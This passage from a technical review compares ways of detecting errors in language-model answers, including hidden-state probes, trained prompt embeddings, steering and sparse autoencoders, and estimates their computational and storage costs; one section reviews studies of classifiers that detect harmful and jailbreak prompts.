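Another experiment supports the claim that these probes measure uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, even though the probe was trained only on questions without passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, the probe may have just learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, which are common in that set and have low entropy because their answers have few possible meanings.

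Semantic entropy probes also have the main weakness of semantic entropy itself. Self-consistent errors are labelled low-entropy in training, so a probe that learned its labels perfectly would rate them as safe. Tan and colleagues trained their probes on correctness labels, and these probes did much better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors.

### Trainable prompt embeddings

An ordinary probe uses whatever hidden states the model produces. Mrykhin and Malykh also train a small part of the model's input. A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. Their method inserts a few extra embeddings and learns their numbers together with the probe's weights. These embeddings act like a prompt but don't have to correspond to real words. The model itself stays unchanged. With five extra embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, training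 adjusts 24,577 values, about six times as many as for an ordinary probe.

They tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and it beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains were larger for larger models. On trivia, the AUROC rose by 0.027 for the smallest model and by 0.113 (from 0.755 to 0.868) for the largest. On medical questions, it rose by 0.101 for the largest model and by only 0.005 for the smallest, which could easily have been chance.

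Training is much slower because every step requires running the language model, whereas an ordinary probe can learn from stored hidden states. Training took about 85 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The method also takes more computation to use. In six of the nine cases, the best place for the extra embeddings was the beginning of the input, where they affect every later hidden state. The operator then has to run the question and answer through the model again instead of reusing the hidden states from when the model wrote the answer.

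The extra embeddings did little to improve transfer. On the same three held-out tests, the probe with these embeddings had an AUROC of 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medical questions and 0.52 on mathematics, where the ordinary probe did slightly better.

Mrykhin and Malykh also tested each detector on other models' trivia answers. The detector built on the 32-billion-parameter model was typically the best, whichever model wrote the answers. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that a larger second model helps most, and suggests that the detecting model's knowledge matters more than access to the hidden states behind the original answer.

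### Flagging a question before the model answers

A probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question can predict an error before the model writes anything. The operator could then send the question to a stronger model or look up relevant documents before paying for a bad answer. *FacLens* (EMNLP 2025) uses such a probe for factual questions. The paper found similar patterns in the hidden states of different models, so an operator could transfer a probe from one model to another at lower cost than building a new one.

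A probe applied before the answer can only predict whether the model tends to get the question right, and can't detect a mistake made while writing the answer. In Orgad and colleagues' results, it scored between 0.06 and 0.23 below the probe at the exact answer. Mrykhin and Malykh narrowed this gap with trained embeddings. In eight of nine cases, their detector, applied before the answer, outperformed an ordinary probe applied after it.

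Roy and colleagues argue that early warning is the main use for probes. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions, comparing probes with a simple confidence score based on the model's token probabilities. The confidence score won for all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by between 0.02 and 0.10. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the results table has 0.660 for the probe and 0.761 for confidence, a gap of 0.101.)

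The comparison may understate what probes can do. The confidence score used the whole response, but the probes used only the position before the response and its first four positions, which may not have included the exact answer. The probes were probably also limited by being trained on at most 500 answers.

The evidence that errors are easiest to detect before the answer is also weak. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC was 0.663 before the answer and 0.580 at the fourth position within it, and two other models showed the same pattern. Roy and colleagues state that the Pythia-1.4B result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. However, with seven tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.007, and theirs is 0.012, so none of the results is significant after the correction.

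Output-based methods can give a warning before the model answers, although Roy and colleagues say they cannot. The model computes its probabilities for the first answer token from the hidden state at the end of the question, so those probabilities are available as soon as the hidden state is. The operator can also ask the model beforehand whether it can answer the question. These methods may be less accurate than a probe, but Roy and colleagues compared probes only with scores computed from finished answers.

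### When the hidden states contain the right answer

A model's hidden states may contain information about the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. On all three tasks, the chosen answers were more accurate overall than the model's usual ones. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of trivia questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, and those where it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

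Some of this gain comes from how they grouped the questions. If one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, taking the most common answer always fails, so any method that sometimes picks a rarer answer will look better. The probe could also choose only from the sampled answers, so the experiment shows that hidden states can help recognise a correct answer the model has already written, but not that a probe could supply one the model never gives. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as a practical remedy.

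They also tested whether a probe could predict the pattern of the 30 answers from the hidden states of one answer. It identified questions with more than ten different answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated errors are thus harder to identify from hidden states too, though this probe had to separate them from other kinds of error as well as from correct answers.

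Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because a probe can be trained to predict the correct result. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model sums such as "327+471=". Using the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model's answer, they trained some probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and others to predict the first digit of the true sum. Both kinds were over 90% accurate in the later layers, even though the model's answer was wrong in half of the examples.

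In the model's later layers, the hidden states for the digits 0 to 9 lie roughly in a circle. One of the probes uses this by projecting a hidden state onto a plane, measuring its angle θ, and predicting the digit as 10θ/2π, so three tenths of a full turn gives 3. This probe was about as accurate as a small neural network with far more trained parameters. A probe that predicted the digit from a position along a straight line failed.

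To check whether the probes had learned to add the two numbers themselves, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5. These were 88% to 100% accurate, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers. If the sum probes had been doing the addition, they should have worked as soon as both numbers were readable. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model does not fully use.

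They detected errors either by comparing the two predicted digits and flagging any disagreement, or by training one small network to predict correctness directly. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The same detectors, without retraining, were about 85% accurate on addition steps in solutions to school mathematics problems, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on those steps. They transferred much better than the detectors Orgad and colleagues tested across datasets, but the task had changed much less. The problems involved only addition, the model wrote each step as an equation in a fixed format, and the detector still read the hidden state at the equals sign.

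### From detecting an error to correcting it

Sun and colleagues had the model redo each step their detector flagged, after adding a short message saying that the step looked suspicious. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and either repeated the error or made a different one in the rest. It changed none of the 22 correct steps flagged by mistake.

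Checking the arithmetic directly would work better for this task. The steps are already written as equations, so a few lines of code could find and correct every wrong sum without reading hidden states. The experiment is more relevant to tasks where no such check exists, but Sun and colleagues did not test any such tasks.

Roy and colleagues tried to correct errors by changing the hidden states themselves, a technique called steering. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers. While the model processed a question it had previously got wrong, they added a multiple of this difference to the hidden state just before the answer. They tried three strengths in each direction on all seven models, but none of the wrong answers became right.

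One explanation is that the difference accompanies errors but doesn't help cause them. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that they might have steered in the wrong way, since they changed only one layer and one token at a time. A result of exactly zero is surprising, because the seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, and even random changes to the hidden states might correct a few. The steering may have left most answers unchanged, or damaged them so badly that a correct one was unlikely.

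Inference-time intervention, an earlier steering method that Roy and colleagues discuss, also pushes hidden states in a direction associated with truth, and it did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA. But because steering doesn't always work, an operator who builds a probe can't assume it will also provide a way to correct errors, and needs a separate plan for the answers it flags, such as withholding them or looking up the facts.

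## Sparse autoencoders as error detectors

The weights of an ordinary probe are hard to interpret because each number in a hidden state contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as living rooms or grammatical mistakes. A detector built on latents could then rely on a few concepts that a person can inspect.

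### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts a hidden state h into a much longer list z, which holds one number, the activation, for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of trained weights, b_enc is a list of trained constants, and σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of the activations to zero. The decoder then builds an approximate copy of the hidden state:

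ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The copy is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the constants in b_dec.

The simplest sparsity rule, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps the k largest values, and JumpReLU keeps a value only if it reaches a threshold learned for that latent. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. One of its SAEs converts the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma 2 9B hidden state into 131,072 latents, of which about 30 are active for a given token.

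Training an SAE requires no labels, only hidden states recorded while the model processes ordinary text, though it takes far more computation than training a probe. For JumpReLU, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalises using many latents, and λ sets its strength. Other SAEs use the sum of the activations as the penalty.

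Suppose a hidden state is (2, 0.3) and the dictionary has two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both are active, the copy is exact, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. If only the first is active, the copy is (2, 0), the squared error is 0.09 and the loss is 0.19. Training therefore favours leaving out the 0.3. If that small number distinguished wrong answers from right ones, a detector that used the latents would lose it.

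### From latents to a detector

To build a detector, a researcher passes the hidden states of labelled answers through the encoder and picks a few latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. For error detection, the score of latent i would be

| (average of zᵢ over wrong answers) − (average of zᵢ over right answers) |

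They keep the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and fit a logistic regression to their activations. With 16 latents, the regression has 17 trained parameters, compared with 3,585 for an ordinary probe on the same hidden state.

A classifier that uses so few values is less likely to fit accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most where an ordinary probe is likely to go wrong: when labels are scarce, some labels are wrong, or the new data differ from the training data. A latent that represents a concept the model uses should also keep its meaning on new data.

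Choosing the latents is itself a way of fitting the labels, which is one reason for doubt. A latent can be active or inactive on each of ten labelled answers, so there are only 1,024 possible patterns. Among 131,072 latents, a few could easily match the labels by chance.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested the hypothesis on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. Another task, recognising whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, is closer to error detection. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

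The comparison was with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw hidden state of the last token: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed hidden state, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had these five methods. In their "quiver of arrows" test, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data for each task and recorded its AUROC on test data, first with only the five baselines available and then with SAE classifiers added. Adding a method can lower the result. For example, if an SAE classifier scores 0.91 on the validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, the SAE classifier is chosen. If it then scores 0.88 on the test data, where logistic regression would have scored 0.89, the result is 0.01 lower than it would have been without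 the SAE.

The quiver test requires reliable validation data, so for wrong labels and changed data they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
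| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
| Changed data | Eight tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the failures on changed data has a clear explanation. A latent that was active on the phrase "living room" detected English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent was not active on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than the concept of a living room. They also had a language model rank latents by relevance and removed those that seemed irrelevant. This raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen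 when the data changed.

SAEs' apparent advantage when classifiers could use every token of the prompt was measured against a weak baseline. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw hidden states when both used the maximum value of each latent or dimension across the prompt. Taking the maximum suits latents, which are zero unless their concept is present, but it works poorly for raw hidden states, whose individual dimensions have no such meaning.

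Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent gain on a random subset of their tasks. SAE classifiers that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of tasks, and taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, and q and v are lists of trained weights. How much each token counts depends on q, and what it adds to the score depends on v. Adding this baseline reduced the share of tasks on which SAEs won to 8.7%.

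### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

At about the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single task in more detail, and published the results in March 2025 as an informal research update. Their classifiers had to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, so the test did not measure how well they detect errors in the model's answers.

Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, pieces of text designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Other prompts were harmless but looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contains. The training set had 4,046 examples and four kinds of jailbreak. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new kinds of jailbreak and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

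An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. No single SAE latent separated even the training examples as well. Classifiers using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar test data, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. This was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted, and it contributed to their decision to do less research on SAEs.

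They considered whether the SAEs were unsuited to chat because their training text contained no replies written by the chat model. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the performance gap between them and the ordinary probe.

To test whether the SAE loses relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original hidden state h. The probe scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data. On the new data, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat. The reconstruction therefore lacks information that matters mainly on new data.

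Lost information is probably only part of the explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might need many latents to describe it. If the dictionary also contains latents for misleading cues, choosing only a few latents does not protect against those cues. Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these causes act together.

*SAEGuardBench*, a benchmark of jailbreak detection, shows larger gaps. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 preprint, compared linear probes on raw hidden states with probes on SAE latents in four models:

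| Model | AUROC, raw hidden states | AUROC, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman attributes the gap to the training loss, which depends mostly on how accurately the SAE copies the large variations in hidden states, so small ones, like the 0.3 in the earlier example, can disappear. One direction that helped separate safe from unsafe prompts accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's copy but 58% of the variance in what the copy left out.

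The Llama 3.1 8B result is worse than chance, which suggests that that SAE or classifier had a problem beyond lost detail. But all four gaps are in the same direction as those Smith and colleagues found.

Neither study settles whether sparse autoencoders improve on probes for detecting errors. Harmful intent is a property of the prompt and, in these tests, was very easy to detect from raw hidden states. Probes for errors usually have much lower AUROCs, so another method has more room to improve on them.

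### Tests on hallucinations and wrong answers

A 2026 replication comes closer to error detection. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found latents in a small Gemma model that distinguish people and things the model knows from ones it does not. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same pattern in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a logistic regression on raw hidden states and 0.859 for a simpler probe that uses only the difference between the two classes' average hidden states.

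Vicentino describes the latent and the probes as statistically indistinguishable because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 for the latent and 0.823 to 0.941 for the logistic regression). But with intervals this wide, the test could easily miss a real difference of 0.07. The test was too small to distinguish the two, so it doesn't show that the latent is as good as the probe. Still, 0.814 is a strong result for a single latent, which may also be easier for a person to interpret.

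The labels are also a poor substitute for errors, because a model can recognise a person and still get a fact about them wrong. Even a perfect detector of unknown entities would miss such errors. In Vicentino's own check, which used a Claude model as judge, Qwen answered incorrectly on 62% of the known entities and correctly on only 8% before any intervention.

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim in favour of SAEs. It reports AUROCs of 0.929 on HaluEval and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which the detector had not trained on, and describes both as the best results so far.

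*HalluSAE* uses Gemma 2 9B and 1,440 labelled training examples. For each layer, Chen and colleagues measure how far the latents' activations are from their average for true answers. The gap between hallucinated and true answers grows sharply from layer 23 to layer 35, so they take latents only from those layers. They then score each latent by

Cᵢ = zᵢ × dᵢ·(u_wrong − u_correct)

where zᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the lists of weights that the model uses to compute the scores of the wrong and correct answer tokens. A high value means that the latent directly favours the wrong token. The 100 latents with the largest average scores go into a logistic regression. The correct answer is needed only for choosing latents, not when the detector is in use.

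Chen and colleagues compared this detector with eight others. The table shows the two strongest and two well-known sampling methods.

| Detector | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| *HalluSAE* | 0.929 | 0.804 |

The other four detectors scored at most 0.64 on HaluEval and 0.71 on TriviaQA. HaloScope also uses hidden states, but it is designed to learn from unlabelled answers, whereas *HalluSAE* had labels for every training example. On TriviaQA, *HalluSAE* led HaloScope by only 0.015.

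The comparison doesn't include a logistic regression on the raw hidden states of layers 23 to 35, trained on the same 1,440 examples, so the improvement could come from the labels or from using thirteen layers at once rather than from the SAE. On the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues tested, logistic regression on raw hidden states did better on average than SAE classifiers.

Some of the results are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues twice tested a version with 420 latents from all 42 layers, and its AUROC on HaluEval is 0.91 in one table and 0.85 in another. That 0.06 difference is most of the 0.085 lead over HaloScope on the same dataset.

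*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adapted *HalluSAE* to detect wrong answers on eight multiple-choice datasets, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.775 with the selected latents and 0.761 with random active ones. The gap was much larger in the original experiments, where selected latents scored 0.93 on HaluEval and random ones 0.76. The adaptation used smaller models and two fixed layers per model, so it is not a full replication. But on these datasets, the detector performed nearly as well without its method of choosing latents.

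Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether the selected latents respond to superficial features of the questions. They measured how strongly each latent's activation depends on the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They ranked the latents on each measure and flagged any in the top 20% on at least one. Of the 711 latents that the adapted *HalluSAE* used, 95.5% were flagged in every setting where it selected them.

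The check ranks latents against each other, so many would fail it in any case. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of all latents (1 − 0.8⁴) would be in the top 20% of at least one. The 95.5% figure is much higher, which suggests that the detector relied heavily on latents tied to question format or subject. These might not predict errors in other kinds of question.

In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' own experiments, classifiers with up to 1,000 latents separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The study did not compare them with an ordinary probe or a token-probability detector. The model's probabilities for the answer letters were available without extra computation, but the study used them as a target for the latents to predict.

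They then changed one latent at a time to test whether it affected the answer. Changing latents that had passed the check for superficial features, within the question or the options, corrected 0.19% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random latents. So a latent can help predict an error even if changing it almost never corrects the error, as Roy and colleagues found for directions in raw hidden states.

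### How much an SAE learns

SAEs might detect errors poorly because they don't find the concepts a model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts for a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., ICML 2026) used artificial hidden states built from known features, which stand in for concepts. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some occurred far more often than others. Each hidden state was a sum of about 20 features. The researchers trained four types of SAE on these states, with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

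They measured the quality of the copies by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. An exact copy gives 1, and always outputting the average gives 0. All four SAEs reached about 0.71. But three of them had latents for only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent ones. If SAEs for real models have the same bias, they are likely to lack latents for rare kinds of error.

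The TopK SAE did even better when all features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions. But Korznikov and colleagues found no such advantage for TopK on the hidden states of a real language model.

For real models, they compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In the second, they fixed the encoder weights instead. In the third, they let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. If the usual tests of SAEs measure whether training has found meaningful concepts, these versions should fail them.

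On Gemma 2 2B, the best partly random SAE scored about as well as a fully trained one on three tests. When a single latent had to recognise a concept such as a profession or a programming language, the partly random SAE had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained one. When a language model used written descriptions of the latents to predict which texts would activate them, its accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. On a test of editing facts, the partly random SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

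Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the random versions "match" trained SAEs. They took the best random version for each measure, and the trained SAEs were significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons. At a later layer of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.806 and the best random version 0.758. Training improves the latents, but by much less than their scores alone suggest.

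The likely reason is that, with 73,728 latents in the dictionary, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A search for the latent that best predicts hallucination will therefore find one that looks good even in a partly random SAE. To show that the latent is meaningful, a researcher would have to repeat the search on a partly random SAE and get a clearly worse result.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

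The best-known reply to the negative results concerns steering rather than detection. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that even simple methods outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark used poorly labelled latents. They instead matched latents to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* used one for all.

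With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but worse than instructing the model in the prompt. This shows that some of the earlier failure came from how researchers chose and used the latents. It provides little evidence about detection, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested how well the latents steered the model and did not compare them with probes as classifiers. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes part of the advantage of training SAEs without labels.

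Other replies do concern detection. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets if they use every latent at every token and record only whether each latent is active. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that the ordinary classifiers in that comparison used only a single token. They also found that recording only whether latents were active did not help significantly.

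Better SAEs might detect more errors. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over time. They acknowledge that even an SAE that had found a model's true concepts might be only slightly better than a probe, so poor detection doesn't prove that the latents are meaningless.

The evidence for SAEs is stronger when they are used to inspect data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their most predictive latents was active on question marks, and found that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes, so the SAE probably improved the ordinary probe's results too. Someone building an error detector could also use latents to discover, for example, that the wrong answers in a dataset are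 longer than the right ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar flaw in another dataset, but they could also find it by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

Rahman proposes using an ordinary probe to flag prompts and an SAE to explain the flags. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active latents had a description related to safety. That doesn't show that the descriptions explain the probe's decisions, since harmless prompts may activate such latents too, and the probe may have used information that the SAE lost. The descriptions can also be wrong. One latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' study recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

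## What a detector costs in computation, labels and engineering

A linear probe adds almost nothing to the computation of an answer. Most of its cost comes earlier, when someone has to label answers and change the software that runs the model. Repeated sampling needs no training labels, but the operator pays for extra answers every time. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how many answers the operator will check before replacing the model. For one version of a model, the net value of a detector is

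net value = N × [e·r·V − c − h × (e·r + (1 − e)·f)] − F

Here N is the number of answers, e is the share that are wrong, r is the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and f is the share of right answers that it flags. V is the loss averted by catching one error, c is the computation for scoring one answer, and h is the cost of reviewing one flag. F is the fixed cost.

The fixed cost of a probe, F, covers labelling answers, fitting the probe, connecting it to the serving software (the program that runs the model for users), and validating it on new answers. Fitting is usually the smallest part, because a logistic regression trains quickly on stored hidden states. Connecting the probe can take much longer, since serving software often returns only text and token probabilities. Output-based detectors also have fixed costs, because the operator needs some labelled answers to set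 and test a threshold. Fixed costs therefore affect a comparison between two detectors only by the difference in F.

### Operations per answer

The example here is a model with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers that writes a 200-token answer. The model uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. The usual convention, which *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) follows in a study of network training, counts these as two operations, so the model performs roughly 16 billion operations for each token it writes.

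| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2 × 8 billion × 200 | 3.2 trillion |
| Five extra answers | 5 × 3.2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| A 70-billion-parameter judge reading 300 tokens | 2 × 70 billion × 300 | 42 trillion |
| Linear probe on one layer, every answer token | 2 × 4,096 × 200 | 1.6 million |
| SAE encoder with 65,536 latents, every answer token | 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 × 200 | 0.1 trillion |

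The probe needs about one two-millionth of the computation used to generate the answer. The SAE encoder needs 65,536 times as much as the probe, which is 3% of the computation used to generate the answer and less than 1% of that needed to generate five extra answers. Perplexity needs less computation than either, because the detector only averages 200 logarithms.

These figures exclude reading the prompt, comparing the sampled answers, and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers, attention adds roughly 4 × 4,096 × 32 operations per token for every earlier token. This increases the total by under 1% for a short question and a 200-token answer, but by about a third after a 10,000-token prompt.

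Operation counts are also only a rough guide to time and money. To generate each token of an answer, the processor has to load the model's weights from memory. If the model generates five extra answers together, they share those loads and can take much less than five times as long as one. Measured running times are therefore more useful when available. Li, Fang and colleagues divided a detector's running time into preparing its inputs, training and scoring, and found that preparing the inputs often took the most time.

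That finding also applies to probes. The figure of 1.6 million operations holds only if the serving software passes on the hidden states as the model writes. If it discards them, the operator has to run the question and answer through the model again, which takes another 3.2 trillion operations for the answer alone. This second run is faster than writing the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once, but the probe then needs about as many operations as an extra answer. Most of its advantage over sampling therefore depends on engineers setting up the software to export hidden states.

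### Training a sparse autoencoder

A detector that uses latents also needs a trained SAE. For the SAE in the table, a forward pass through the encoder and decoder takes 4 × 4,096 × 65,536 operations per token, or about 1.1 billion. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, the ratio used in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The two passes together take about 3.2 billion operations per token.

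The language model first has to compute the hidden state, which takes up to 16 billion operations per token, or about half that for a middle layer if the run stops there. So running the language model takes more computation than training the SAE. For 500 million tokens, the total is about 10 million trillion operations, as much as generating 3 million answers. One processor running at an assumed 100 trillion useful operations per second would need about 27 hours, which would cost a little over 50 dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour.

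Published figures for training a single SAE are of the same order of magnitude. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training an SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, used a method that can train an SAE for a model of that size on a single A100.

Large public collections cost far more, because they contain many SAEs and use more text for each. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports training more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, using over 20% of GPT-3's training computation. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the figure for the same project as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training computation. Under the assumptions above, training one SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens would cost between 430 and 1,700 dollars for the 8-billion-parameter example. That is less than the cost of a few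 weeks of an engineer's time, so computation is probably not the main obstacle to building a single detector.

An operator may be able to download an SAE instead. The Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-8B in *Qwen-Scope*, with the same hidden-state size and about the same number of latents as in the example. But each SAE fits one layer of one model, and these fit the base version, which has not been trained for chat. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this mismatch in *Gemma Scope 2* by further training the base models' SAEs on the chat models' replies. They still describe comprehensive SAE collections as costly compared with probing.

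Less training text may be enough for some purposes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. In the test most like detection, which used a single latent to recognise a known concept, SAEs trained on less data did about as well as those trained on 500 million tokens. But they learned mostly different latents. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. A detector can still work with different latents if they predict errors. The difference matters more to an operator who wants to explain a flag, because the concept in the explanation might disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

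That experiment may also have saved less computation than one would infer from the token counts. Ghosh and colleagues discarded all but 1% to 10% of the hidden states after the language model had computed them, and computing them is the larger part of the work. To save that computation as well, an operator would have to run less text through the language model, which is a slightly different experiment.

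### Storage and access

Saving hidden states for SAE training takes a lot of disk space. *Llama Scope* puts the requirement at about 2 terabytes, on disks that can deliver 500 megabytes per second. Its own method computes the hidden states during training instead, but has to recompute them for each further SAE on the same layer. *Gemma Scope* used about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes), and Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for its successor.

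Probes need much less storage, unless the operator keeps hidden states from live traffic for later retraining. At two bytes per number, one layer's states for a 200-token answer take 1.6 megabytes, so a million answers take 1.6 terabytes, or 52 terabytes for all 32 layers. Keeping only one layer's average state per answer takes 8 gigabytes for the same million answers. Their text takes about 1 gigabyte.

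Keeping the text and recomputing hidden states only for the labeled answers is usually cheaper. For 5,000 answers, this takes about 16,000 trillion operations, or less than three minutes at the speed assumed above. The operator must still have the model version that generated the answers.

Customers of closed models can't do any of this on the model that writes their answers. They can run the question and answer through an open model and put a probe on that model, much as Tan and colleagues and Mrykhin and Malykh did with answers from other models. But with an 8-billion-parameter open model, this takes about 4 trillion operations for a 50-token question and a 200-token answer, and the customer has to host a second model.

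### When a probe pays for itself

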